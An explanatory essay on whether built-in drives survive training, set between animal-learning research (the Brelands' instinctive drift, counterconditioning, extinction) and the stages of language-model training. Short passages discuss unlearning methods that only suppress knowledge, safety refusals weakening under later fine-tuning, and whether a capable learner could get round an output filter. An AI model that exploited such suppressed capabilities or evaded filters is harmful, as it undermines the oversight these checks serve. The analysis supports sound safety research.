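# Whether built-in drives survive learning: instinctive drift in trained animals and its bearing on AI

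## Reinforcement, instinct and the places a built-in drive can sit

In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a pig that had learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank for food. Over some weeks it became slower and slower, because it kept dropping the coins on the way and rooting them along the ground with its snout. Rooting was a built-in tendency, which here means anything a learner has before a given course of training begins, including appetites, fixed rules for scoring success and habits left over from earlier training. Psychologists studying animals have asked for more than sixty years when such tendencies outlast training, when training removes them, and when the two share control of behaviour. AI developers now face a version of this question, because they want some of their systems' constraints, rewards and early habits to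 survive a great deal of later training, perhaps including changes that the systems make to themselves.

### Two kinds of conditioning

A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits on command soon sits more readily. Psychologists call this instrumental or operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. The same dog may also drool when it hears the biscuit tin open, even though drooling does nothing to bring the biscuit. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts an event and responds to the signal with innate behavior. The dog has learned that the sound comes before food, and dogs drool at food without being taught.

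B. F. Skinner, who built a science of behaviour on instrumental rewards, thought Pavlovian learning was minor and mainly concerned glands and reflexes. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) collects the evidence against that opinion. In one experiment it describes, a lever slid into a rat's chamber and lit up for 15 seconds before a reward arrived, whatever the rat did. The rats came to approach, lick and gnaw the lever when the reward was food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when the reward was brain stimulation.

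An experimenter can arrange Pavlovian learning without instrumental reward, but Lewon and Domjan doubt that anyone can arrange instrumental learning without Pavlovian learning. In every instrumental procedure, the animal responds in some situation and then gets a reward, so it can always learn that the situation predicts the reward. A pig that carries a coin to a bank for food, for example, sees the coin shortly before it eats, so it can learn that the coin predicts food.

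### Responses and drives

Rooting, in which a pig pushes and turns things with its snout, is an innate response, a movement that members of a species make without learning it. Hunger is a drive, a built-in source of motivation. It makes a pig seek food but doesn't determine how, so a hungry pig may root, walk to a trough or carry a coin. Trainers who use food rely on the drive and try to change only the response.

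In pigs, too, it can be hard to separate foraging out of hunger from foraging for its own sake. Farmers commonly limit pregnant sows to about 60–70% of what they would eat if allowed, and the hunger gives the sows more reason to forage. But *Welfare of pigs on farm* reports that sows still explore to some extent even when their nutritional needs are met. Young pigs kept indoors, usually with constant access to feed, spend more than half of their active time eating or foraging at the floor and the pen. Some pigs will work hard to reach material they can root in, which *Pigs Like It Varied* takes as a sign that foraging is rewarding in itself. Because pigs root for its own sake as well as from hunger, a trainer should not expect a well-fed pig to stop.

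### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and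 dates in office and stops.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the network still predicts the next token, but each example is a request followed by a good answer.

Reinforcement learning replaces examples with a score. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes that rule to increase the reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is an answer, and the policy is the model itself. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. It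 may also come from a program, such as the unit tests for computer code and exact-match checks on answers that Verma (2026) lists in *What Broke & Why*.

The thermostat starts with a random policy, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with the policy it learned in earlier stages of training. Developers try to keep much of that policy. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the usual algorithms raise the reward while limiting the updates, so that the model does not lose its command of language. Many developers also add a KL penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from their starting values.

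*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A middle stage added 100 billion more, chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 to 100 billion taught the models to handle long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning followed. For the larger reasoning model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and everything after it took about nine. Lambert estimates that later training used only about 5% of the computing behind DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, but expects later training's share to keep growing.

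Researchers disagree about how much the later stages of training change a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's style a lot, but he rejects the hypothesis as a general account. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a wide range of reasoning tests. If that is right, later training can change more than a model's style.

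### Four places for a built-in tendency

A built-in tendency can sit in the reward, the starting policy, the architecture, or outside the learner as a filter on its actions. How later training can affect it depends on where it sits.

Hunger is part of the reward. It determines which outcomes count as good and leaves the animal to find the means, much as the temperature band does for the thermostat. There is some evidence that tendencies built into the reward carry over well to new conditions. In the experiments of *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), researchers passed only a learned reward function from one simulated agent's lifetime to the next. The reward still guided new learners, and learners in environments whose workings had changed, where copied policies generalised poorly. These were carefully designed test environments, very unlike the settings in which pigs or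 chatbots learn. The comparison with hunger is also loose for language models, because a pig still gets hungry after training ends, while a reward model is a separate network that developers use during training and normally leave out of the product. The finished model keeps only the habits that the reward produced.

Rooting belongs to the starting policy, since an untrained pig is likely to push a loose object on the ground with its snout. It probably belongs to the reward as well, since pigs will work for the chance to root. The counterpart in a language model's starting policy is the base model's tendency to continue text as a web page would. But evolution shaped rooting over many generations, while the base model learned its habits from examples, through changes to the same weights that later training changes. Evidence that innate responses resist training is therefore weak evidence that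 pretrained habits do.

Architecture is the layout of the learner, as distinct from its weights, the values that training sets. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, an early study that combined simulated evolution with learning, describes genes as specifying the coarse attributes of a nervous system and experience as refining them. In an AI system, an engineer specifies the coarse attributes instead. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so even before training it tends to treat a cat on the left like a cat on the right. Training changes what the detectors respond to, but the network still applies them at every position. An engineer can keep this layout and replace every weight, but nobody can do the same with a pig, because its innate responses themselves depend on how its nerves connect.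 The line between architecture and starting policy is therefore much harder to draw in animals.

Breland and Breland give a good example of a constraint outside the learner. They trained caged chickens to bat a small ball up a toy field by pulling a loop through an opening in the cage. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, birds that had performed well jumped onto the field and chased the ball, which they had never been able to reach before. The cage had limited what the chickens could do without changing their tendency to chase the ball. A nose ring has a similar effect on pigs. *A Review of the Effects of Non-Straw Enrichment on Tail Biting* reports that ringed pigs, which cannot root, explore rooting material by chewing, sniffing and handling it instead.

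A program that checks a model's answers and blocks some of them is the AI equivalent of the cage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to make language models forget, similarly distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge by changing the model's parameters from methods that only suppress it. Suppression can act on the input text, the network's internal activity or the scores from which it picks its next token, so some of it happens inside the model. The animal parallel is weakest here, because a cage is not innate to a chicken, and a filter is built in only in the sense that somebody put it there before the training began. The chickens illustrate what can happen when a filter is removed, but they are little help in judging whether a capable learner with a strong incentive would find a way round one.

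### Persist, erode, compete

Suppose an observer records the share of coins that a pig roots on the way to the bank in each session. The tendency to root persists if that share stays near its level before training, or returns to it, even though rooting loses the pig food. It erodes if the share falls and stays down, including when the observer tests the pig in another pen, after a month's break or when it is hungrier. It competes with the training if the pig keeps both rooting and carrying coins, and the balance shifts with conditions such as the pig's hunger or how reliably the coin signals food. For a language model, the observer would measure the share of prompts that bring out the old behaviour after each further round of training.

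An observer can't distinguish these cases from a single count. If a pig roots half its coins, the drive and the training may have reached a stable compromise, the training may be partway through eroding the drive, or the drive may be returning. The observer has to track the rate of rooting over time and change the conditions to see how it responds.

### Erased or suppressed

Even when the count of a behaviour falls to zero, the tendency behind it may remain. Learning theorists met this problem in extinction, where experimenters repeatedly present a signal without the food it used to predict. The response fades, and the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of Pavlovian learning, implied that the association behind it faded too. Few researchers now believe that. *The computational nature of memory modification* reviews the reasons: the response can return after time passes (spontaneous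 recovery), after the animal meets the food again without the signal (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned (renewal). Instrumental behaviour can also return. In resurgence, an extinguished action reappears when rewards worsen for the action that replaced it. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) studied this effect alongside spontaneous recovery in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*.

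The speed of relearning offers a finer test. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones brought sugar water half the time, and measured how much the mice licked in anticipation. One group then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped licking to it. When the sugar returned, they resumed licking within a few trials, much faster than they had first learned. A second group also heard the first tone without sugar, but these trials were mixed with ones where the other tone still brought sugar. These mice relearned no faster than they had first learned, and 40% of them never resumed licking to the first tone.

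Jeong and colleagues conclude that ordinary extinction left the memory intact and that the mixed procedure erased it, because it gave the mice rewards that the first tone had not preceded. When they silenced dopamine neurons at the moment of those rewards, fast relearning came back, which supports their account. The mice that never resumed responding fit it less well, since a mouse with no memory of the association should learn like a beginner. They suggest that these mice had become hesitant to act on an association that had once failed to bring a reward. These results concern a learned response and do not show that any procedure would erase an innate one.

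Researchers who try to make AI systems forget have run into the same difficulty. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied a restoration test to 12 forgetting methods for image classifiers. For most of the methods, they could recover much of the supposedly deleted information from the network's internal representations, information that tests of its outputs would have missed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a comparable test for language models, in which researchers retrain the model on part of the forgotten material and check whether other parts, absent from the retraining, also return. If they do, some neurons had probably come to block the knowledge without removing it. A tendency that returns this easily was never erased, but a failure to return doesn't prove erasure, because an untried test might still bring the tendency back.

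### Built in for whom?

A pig trainer can take the animal's instincts as given, but what counts as built into a language model depends on when a trainer starts working on it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Refusal is the new lesson, and the training has to override habits from pretraining. If a customer then fine-tunes the same model on company records, refusal is already built in and the records are the new lesson.

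The Olmo 3 release includes the model at every stage, so one user can begin reinforcement learning from the base model and another from the finished chat model. They will disagree about what the model had at the start. The border between pretraining and later training is also partly a convention, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the middle stage, before post-training began.

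A general claim that built-in tendencies outlast later training can therefore imply either that safety training will persist or that it will weaken. If models slide back towards what they learned in their earliest and largest body of training, the refusals should weaken when the customer fine-tunes, even on harmless records, but if models tend to keep whatever behaviour they had before the latest round, the refusals should survive.

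## The case that instinct returns: the Brelands' trained animals

Keller and Marian Breland, who proposed that trained behaviour drifts back towards instinct, had built a business on the expectation that it would not. They worked in Skinner's laboratory at the University of Minnesota in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *B.F. Skinner and Animal Behavior*, Marian proofread Skinner's first major book, *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), whose title the couple later parodied. During the war they helped Skinner teach pigeons to guide bombs. On a related project in 1943, Keller and Skinner trained a pigeon to swipe at a ball. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner says that seeing this persuaded Keller to give up a promising career in psychology and train animals commercially.

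The Brelands opened their company, Animal Behavior Enterprises, in 1947. According to Time's *I.Q. Zoo*, Keller trained most animals by repeatedly giving them food immediately after the desired action. In 1951, the couple's first report to fellow psychologists argued that laboratory principles could control behaviour outside the laboratory in a wide range of species. They later called this report wholly optimistic. Ten years after it was published, they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. They still thought they had proved their point, but they had also had a series of similar failures.

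### Five cases

Breland and Breland expected no trouble from their raccoon, which was tame and had a good appetite. They gave it food for picking up a coin, and it learned this easily. Then they required it to drop the coin into a 5-inch metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the trainers asked for two coins per reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the trainers gave up their planned display of a raccoon saving money.

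The coin-carrying pigs had a similar job and at first did it well. A pig usually had to bank four or five coins for one reward, and early on it ran back eagerly for each new coin. After weeks or months, the pig usually began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. The trainers suspected that it was not hungry enough, but the rooting grew stronger even when they made the pig much hungrier. Eventually it took about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

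Two of the cases involved chickens that treated a moving object as prey or food. In one exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside, which rolled down a 16-inch slide. The chicken then got food for knocking the capsule out to the customer, which took only one or two pecks. Most chickens soon learned to do this. About 20% of them began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, which earned no food, and some did this with more than half of their capsules. In the other case, the toy baseball game, the chickens that chased the ball after the cage was removed knocked it off the field and kept pecking at it across the floor. They never got food for this, but they chased the ball so persistently that the trainers had to put the cage back.

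The fifth case is a chicken that seemed to dance. The trainers wanted a chicken simply to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of their chickens began to scratch at the platform while they waited, and about another quarter pecked at spots or developed some other habit. Longer waits made the scratching more persistent. The trainers turned it into an exhibit in which the bird started a four-note tune, then scratched about twice a second for 15 seconds until its food arrived. In a three-hour working day, a chicken might make over 10,000 scratches, although it only needed to keep its weight on the platform.

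Breland and Breland set the dancing chicken apart from their other cases because Skinner's followers could already explain it. In 1948 Skinner had described what he called superstition in pigeons. If food happens to arrive just after a bird turns its head, the bird may turn its head more often. The next delivery is then likely to follow another turn, which strengthens the useless habit. A chicken that scratched just before the feeder opened could have learned its dance this way.

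### How drift differs from bad training

An animal may fail at a task because it never learned what the trainer wanted, or because it is tired, bored or full. The Brelands' case depends on a combination of features that these ordinary reasons do not explain.

The pigs carried coins quickly and cleanly for weeks before their behaviour deteriorated, so they had learned the task. The evidence for a gradual decline comes mostly from them, because the timing is less clear in the other cases. The raccoon clung to its coin as soon as the trainers introduced the box, though its rubbing worsened later. Most of the capsule-grabbing chickens changed when the trainers switched from stationary capsules to rolling ones, and the baseball-playing chickens changed when the trainers removed the cage. In these birds, a new sight or opportunity seems to have triggered the behaviour, with no sign that long training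 was necessary.

The errors also matched each species' way of getting food. Pigs root for food. Raccoons rub and dip theirs, which may remove the shell of a crayfish. Chickens pound seed pods and insects, and scratch the ground before they eat. The raccoon and the pigs had nearly the same task, putting coins into a container for food, but failed at it in different ways. A confusing task or a badly timed reward would not by itself make one animal rub and the other root, so a trainer would have needed to know the species to predict the error.

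Psychologists of the time spoke of a law of least effort, which held that an animal that can get the same reward in two ways settles on the easier one. The Brelands' animals did the opposite. A pig that rooted its coin and tossed it in the air used more energy than it would have by carrying it, and delayed its food by minutes when nothing in the setup required a delay.

The Brelands reported that hunger made the problem worse. Trainers usually deal with a slow animal by making it hungrier, which should work if a pig dawdles because it doesn't much want food. But if hunger strengthens all the behaviours pigs use to find food, it will strengthen rooting too. The pig could then get caught in a loop, in which it misses food by rooting, gets hungrier and roots more. However, the Brelands described no pigs kept at ordinary hunger for comparison. The rooting was already getting worse every day,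 so some or all of the increase might have happened anyway.

Breland and Breland drew a principle from these cases that they named instinctive drift. When an animal has strong instinctive behaviours close to the response a trainer teaches, it will move towards the instinctive behaviour as training continues, even if it then gets its food later or not at all. They also stated the principle more briefly as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." The short version is better known, but it omits the condition that the instinctive behaviour be close to the taught one. Without that condition, the thousands of animals that kept performing as taught would be counterexamples.

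### Three assumptions

The Brelands thought their failures exposed assumptions that psychologists of learning had made without stating them. These included the beliefs that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species matter so little that a law found in rats will hold for pigs, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well. After 14 years of training animals, they concluded that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and place in nature.

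The Brelands described the cases as "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", and some behaviourists thought the couple had abandoned behaviourism. Marian denied this in a 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing. She said they had never meant to abandon operant conditioning and had only wanted to persuade people to look at other animals again, at a time when psychologists used little but rats and pigeons. The company's history supports her account. It went on training animals by reward for decades and had handled more than 15,000 animals from 140 species by the time it closed.

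### Rats and ball bearings

In *A Study of Misbehavior* (1978), Boakes, Poli, Lockwood and Goodall reproduced the effect in laboratory rats trained to drop a ball bearing down a hole. Rats that worked for food came to mouth the ball, paw at it and pull it back repeatedly before they let it go, much as the raccoon had done with its coins. Rats that worked for water did much less of this. Both groups used the same ball and hole, so the awkwardness of the task or a general liking for small round objects can't explain the difference. This supports the Brelands' claim that the intruding behaviour is part of how an animal gets food.

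Timberlake, Wahl and King (1982), in *Stimulus and Response Contingencies in the Misbehavior of Rats*, rolled a ball bearing through a rat's chamber without requiring the rat to do anything with it. Rats still seized and chewed the ball when it regularly came before food, but they showed much less interest when it did not predict food. Pairing the ball with food was enough to make the rats treat it somewhat like food, even without a task.

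Animal trainers teach a complicated action by shaping, which means rewarding rough attempts at first and then only closer and closer ones. A person has to judge each attempt in a moment and could easily reward some fiddling with the coin by mistake, which might explain the misbehaviour. Midgley, Lea and Kirby (1989) had a computer judge the attempts by fixed rules while rats learned to deposit ball bearings. Misbehaviour still appeared, so it does not depend on a human trainer's mistakes. Using a computer doesn't rule out all accidental rewards, though. If a rat chews the ball and then drops it down the hole, food still follows soon after the chewing.

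These experiments are stronger evidence for the effect than the Brelands' stories, but they also suggest a different explanation of it. The word "drift" suggests that training displaced an old habit, which then crept back. Rooting is certainly old, but if the pigs were like Timberlake's rats, they came to root at the coin partly because the trainers kept following it with food. Each successful trip to the bank would then have made the coin a better signal of food and the pigs more likely to root at it. This would explain why the pigs went wrong so late, and it would mean that the training helped cause its own breakdown. Researchers have pursued the idea with omission schedules, in which touching the object cancels the food, and with computational models, such as the one in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016), which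 combines instinct with learning.

### Easy and hard lessons

Other researchers challenged the assumption that animals can learn to connect any two things. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they licked it. They later made some of the rats ill with radiation or a drug, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, and those that had been shocked avoided only the light and noise. Both groups had met the same cues, but each learned mainly about the kind that would be a useful warning in nature, where bad food has a taste and an attacker makes a noise.

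Bolles (1970) made a similar argument about responses in *Species-Specific Defense Reactions and Avoidance Learning*. Rats soon learn to run or jump away from a place where they are about to get a shock, but they are very slow to learn to press a lever to prevent the same shock. Some never learn, although rats readily press levers for food. Bolles proposed that a frightened animal has only a few responses available, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and that it quickly learns to avoid danger only if one of these works. In the wild, an animal that had to find out by trial and error how to escape a predator would usually be killed before it learned.

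Both findings strongly support the Brelands' claim that some lessons are easier to learn than others, but they are weaker evidence for drift. Bolles's rats had difficulty while they were learning, whereas the pigs had learned their task and then lost it. A built-in tendency could make a behavior hard to teach without causing the animal to lose it later.

### Skinner's reply

Skinner heard about the effect before the paper came out. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* (2020), he recalls that Keller described it to the Harvard pigeon researchers in 1960, and that they were impressed and "far from 'disturbed.'" Marian, however, told CattleDog Publishing that Skinner at first read the paper as an abandonment of behaviour analysis, and that she and Skinner later made up.

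Skinner gave his considered answer in *Herrnstein and the Evolution of Behaviorism* (1977), a reply to the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who thought that findings of this kind called for changes in behaviourism. Skinner thought his own account could accommodate them. He argued that behaviour is shaped by both the evolution of the species and the life of the individual, and that these influences may conflict. Inherited behaviour sometimes intrudes on learned behaviour, as it did in the pigs. People also learn to suppress inherited behaviour, and he described civilisation as an enormous collection of such cases.

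Part of this reply holds up well. Midgley and Morris (1997), in *Skinner's Behaviorism and the Nature-Nurture Dichotomy*, trace the same position through Skinner's writing from 1966 onwards. He held that natural selection shapes innate behaviour over generations much as reward shapes learned behaviour over a lifetime, and that both work by changing the animal's body, including its nervous system. Skinner therefore did not believe in the blank slate, whatever other behaviourists assumed. But he rejected "instinct" as an explanation. In his view, someone who says that a spider spins webs because it has a web-spinning instinct is inventing a cause when the real one is still unknown. The same objection applies to the Brelands, because if the only evidence for a strong rooting instinct is that the pig roots, the instinct can't explain the rooting.

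The examples from civilisation also show that learned behaviour does not always give way to inherited behaviour. People sit still through long meetings and wait for others to be served before they eat, and these habits last for decades.

Skinner's reply is much weaker as an explanation of the pigs. He allowed that either history may prevail, but he gave no rule for predicting which one will. The Brelands offered a rough one, that trouble is likely when the task resembles the animal's own way of getting food. They also complained that nothing in their behaviourist training had prepared them for these failures, and saying afterwards that the theory allowed for them does not answer that complaint. The experiments with food and water also partly address Skinner's complaint about instinct. A researcher who knows how rats handle food can predict before training that the ball bearing will cause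 more trouble when the reward is food rather than water.

The Brelands allowed that the dancing chicken's behaviour could be superstition, a habit formed because food happened to follow it, but this doesn't easily explain what the other animals did. It could account for some rooting, since a pig that rooted a coin and then banked it still got food. But the food followed the deposit more closely than the rooting, and it came sooner on trips when the pig didn't root, so reward should have favoured plain carrying. The chickens that dragged capsules into the cage got no food for doing so. Accidental rewards should also produce different habits in different animals, but pig after pig took to rooting.

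Later work cast doubt on superstition as an explanation even for pigeons. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's experiment, giving pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did, and kept a closer record of their behaviour. Most of the birds came to peck as the next delivery approached, while earlier in the interval they were more likely to pace or turn in circles. Chance pairings with food are unlikely to lead so many birds to the same response, and pigeons eat by pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag interpreted the behaviour of the Brelands' animals in the same way, as food-related behaviour that appeared when food was on its way. On that interpretation, the dancing chicken may belong with the other cases after all.

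### The animals that kept to their training

The 1961 paper doesn't show how often animals drift. Breland and Breland wrote that they had picked their examples "more or less at random", but they picked them from among their failures. The paper gives rough percentages for two groups of chickens, but it doesn't say how many pigs the couple trained to carry coins or how many of those never took to rooting, and its raccoon example comes from a single animal. It contains no session-by-session records, so readers can't check how fast the rooting grew or whether it levelled off.

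The porpoises and whales that swallowed their balls and inner tubes fit the pattern of drift well, but some of the other failures that the Brelands mention in passing may have little to do with it. Hamsters that stopped working after four or five rewards may have been full or frightened, and rabbits that would not go to the feeder can hardly have been driven by a food-getting instinct. The Brelands also declined to discuss how a trainer might overcome these problems, which suggests that they thought some of them could be overcome.

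The Brelands' successfully trained animals performed at a popular roadside attraction. Macmillan's *Keller and Marian Breland's "IQ Zoo"* lists ducks that played the piano, reindeer that worked a printing press, chickens that walked a tightrope and raccoons that played basketball. The raccoons are the most interesting because they too had to put an object into a container for food. A basketball is too big to rub between two paws, which may be why they let go of it. If so, a fairly small change in the task was enough to stop the instinct from interfering.

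The successes are no fairer a sample than the failures. A business keeps the acts that work and drops the ones that don't, as the Brelands dropped the raccoon with its coins, and some acts work because instinct helps. The dancing chicken, for example, was scratching, which chickens do by instinct. A long list of reliable performers is therefore weak evidence of how well training holds up when it works against an animal's instincts. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose the tasks beforehand, rate how closely each one resembles the way the species feeds, and count how many animals drift and how many don't.

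## The case that learning remakes innate responses

The Brelands trained pigs to carry coins, but the pigs' innate rooting got in the way. Other researchers have used training to change an innate reaction itself, and some changed it so much that the animals behaved very differently from others of their species. Dogs salivated at a painful shock, kittens lived peacefully with rats, and mice ignored a shadow that looked like a diving bird of prey. These experiments support the view, opposite to the Brelands', that an innate response is only the reaction an animal starts with and that the right experience can replace it.

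### A shock that signals food

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov compared an inborn reflex to a private telephone line, which is always connected, and a learned reflex to a call through an exchange, where someone first has to join the wires. Many of his experiments used a signal that meant little to a dog beforehand, such as the beat of a metronome. Erofeeva, a researcher in his laboratory, instead used a strong electric current to the skin, which a dog normally struggles violently to escape.

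She followed the shock with food until the dog treated it as a signal for food. By then, Pavlov (1927) reports in *Conditioned Reflexes*, the shock provoked no defensive reaction. Instead, the dog turned its head to where food usually arrived, smacked its lips and salivated heavily. Burns, and pricks deep enough to draw blood, could also become signals for food. Psychologists use the term counterconditioning for pairing an unpleasant signal with something pleasant, or the reverse.

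Pavlov reports that the pulse and breathing of these dogs hardly changed during the shock, although both change markedly when a shock has not become a signal for food. Since a dog can't easily hold its pulse steady, this suggests that the training did more than teach the dogs to stand still for food while remaining just as distressed.

The method failed when the current passed through skin lying directly over bone. Pavlov concluded that one inborn reflex can give way to another only if the second is stronger and matters more to the animal's survival. Dogs fighting over food ignore skin wounds, so he ranked feeding above defending against such wounds. He ranked self-preservation above feeding because damage to bone signals a much greater danger.

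Skinner's objection to "instinct" could also be raised against this rule. If the only evidence that one reflex is stronger is that training failed to override it, its strength can't explain the failure. Pavlov's remark about dogs fighting over food partly answers the objection, because it ranks the reflexes without using the training results. He also found that learned food reflexes form quickly in a hungry dog, and slowly or not at all in one that has just eaten. A researcher could therefore test the rule by varying a dog's hunger and checking whether the strongest shock it will accept as a signal for food is milder when it is well fed.

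Erofeeva's success and the Brelands' failures may have the same cause. In both, the animals began to respond to an object or event that regularly came before food with the behaviour their species directs at food. The pigs performed badly because the trainers wanted them to let go of the coin. The dogs stopped reacting defensively to the shock because an animal that is salivating and looking for food is not trying to escape. Learning changed how the dogs reacted to a shock, but the new reaction was as innate as the old one.

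### Kittens raised with rats

The Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo went further than Pavlov and helped lead a movement against the whole idea of instinct. He complained that psychologists called a behaviour instinctive without finding out how young animals came to do it. Rat-killing by cats seemed a safe example of an instinct, so in *The Genesis of the Cat's Responses to the Rat* (1930) he studied how it develops.

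Kuo raised 21 kittens with adult cats that killed rats in front of them, and 18 (86%) became rat-killers. Of 20 kittens raised alone, 9 (45%) killed rats. He raised another 18 with a rat as a cage-mate from an early age, and only 3 (17%) killed any rats. Even those three spared the kind of rat they had grown up with. Kuo later let the kittens that had not killed rats watch other cats do it. Most of those raised alone then began killing, but hardly any of those raised with rats did.

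Kuo argued that if cats have an instinct to kill rats, they must also have an instinct to love them. Each behavior appeared reliably under the right upbringing, so he saw no reason to call one natural and the other learned. The groups were small, but the gap between 86% and 17% is far too large to be due to chance.

Nearly half of the kittens raised alone killed rats without ever having seen it done, which is hard for Kuo to explain unless kittens have some innate tendency that shapes how they respond to their first rat. That tendency could be a general readiness to chase and bite small moving things, with no built-in idea of a rat. This would fit all of Kuo's results, because early contact with rats could teach a kitten not to chase them. His experiment is good evidence that upbringing can determine whether an innate tendency ever appears. It is weaker evidence that training can remove a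 tendency that has already developed, because the kittens raised with rats met them before they had killed anything.

### Mice that stop fleeing

More recent experiments have followed such a change inside the brain. A mouse runs for shelter the first time it sees a dark disc expand overhead, as the outline of a diving bird would. Two regions low in the brain, the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey, produce this escape and can do so without the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) investigated how mice learn to stop fleeing.

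Mice that could reach a shelter often kept fleeing through many repetitions over several sessions, possibly because an animal that always runs away has little chance to discover that the shadow is harmless. The researchers therefore put a barrier in front of the shelter and showed the mice a faint disc, then progressively darker ones. When the researchers removed the barrier, the mice rarely fled even from the darkest disc.

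The researchers had altered some of the mice so that light delivered through a fibre could silence chosen parts of the brain. They first silenced a group of higher visual areas, parts of the cortex that carry out later stages of visual processing. Untrained mice still fled as usual. Mice with these areas silenced during training did not learn to ignore the disc and kept fleeing afterwards. But when the researchers silenced the same areas after training, the mice continued to ignore the disc. The mice therefore needed these areas to learn the new behaviour but not to keep it.

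The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, or vLGN, a small region deep in the brain. It receives signals from the eyes and the cortex, and most of its neurons inhibit other neurons, including those in the superior colliculus that set off flight. When the researchers silenced only the connections from the higher visual areas to the vLGN during training, the mice failed to learn. Silencing the connections from the same areas to the superior colliculus did not prevent learning. When the researchers silenced the vLGN itself in trained mice, the mice fled again until the silencing ended.

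Mederos and colleagues also worked out much of what changes at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Before training, other inhibitory neurons suppress the vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas. During training, the vLGN releases endocannabinoids, chemicals made by the brain that are similar to the active ones in cannabis. These lastingly reduce the chance that the incoming inhibitory connections will release their transmitter. The vLGN neurons can then respond more to the disc, and they inhibit the superior colliculus more strongly.

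Several results support this sequence. In trained mice, inhibitory signals reached these neurons less often but were just as large, as one would expect if the connections released transmitter less often. Drugs that blocked endocannabinoids in the vLGN during training prevented learning. A drug that imitated endocannabinoids stopped untrained mice from fleeing for a long time, and directly stimulating the neurons stopped them for as long as the stimulation lasted. Both interventions produced the learned behaviour in mice with no experience of the disc, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found a cause of it.

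Training increases the inhibition acting on the circuit that produces flight, but the circuit is still there. The paper's title suggests instead that new behaviour is written over an old instinct.

### Whether the old response is still there

The main objection to the case for learning is that an innate response may survive training even when it no longer shows. Research on extinction gives good reason to take this objection seriously, because extinguished responses often return with time, in a different place, or after the animal encounters the food or shock again.

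Bouton argues in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds a second lesson. A tone that first predicted a shock and later predicted nothing becomes like a word with two meanings. He extends the argument to counterconditioning, in which the signal comes to predict a different kind of event. On this account, a signal can keep its old meaning even while the animal is not using it.

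The surroundings help determine which meaning the animal uses. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes that researchers have found renewal, the return of an extinguished response in a different place, in people, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and punishments. It infers that at least one component of extinction must be learning to hold back a response in a particular context. Extinction could still involve some real unlearning as well. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues also allow for this in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, where they write that extinction depends "at least partly" on new learning tied to its context.

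This research mostly concerns learned responses, so it doesn't prove that innate ones survive in the same way, but its tests can be applied to them. If a changed innate reaction returns after a few weeks, in a new room or after a fright, it was only suppressed.

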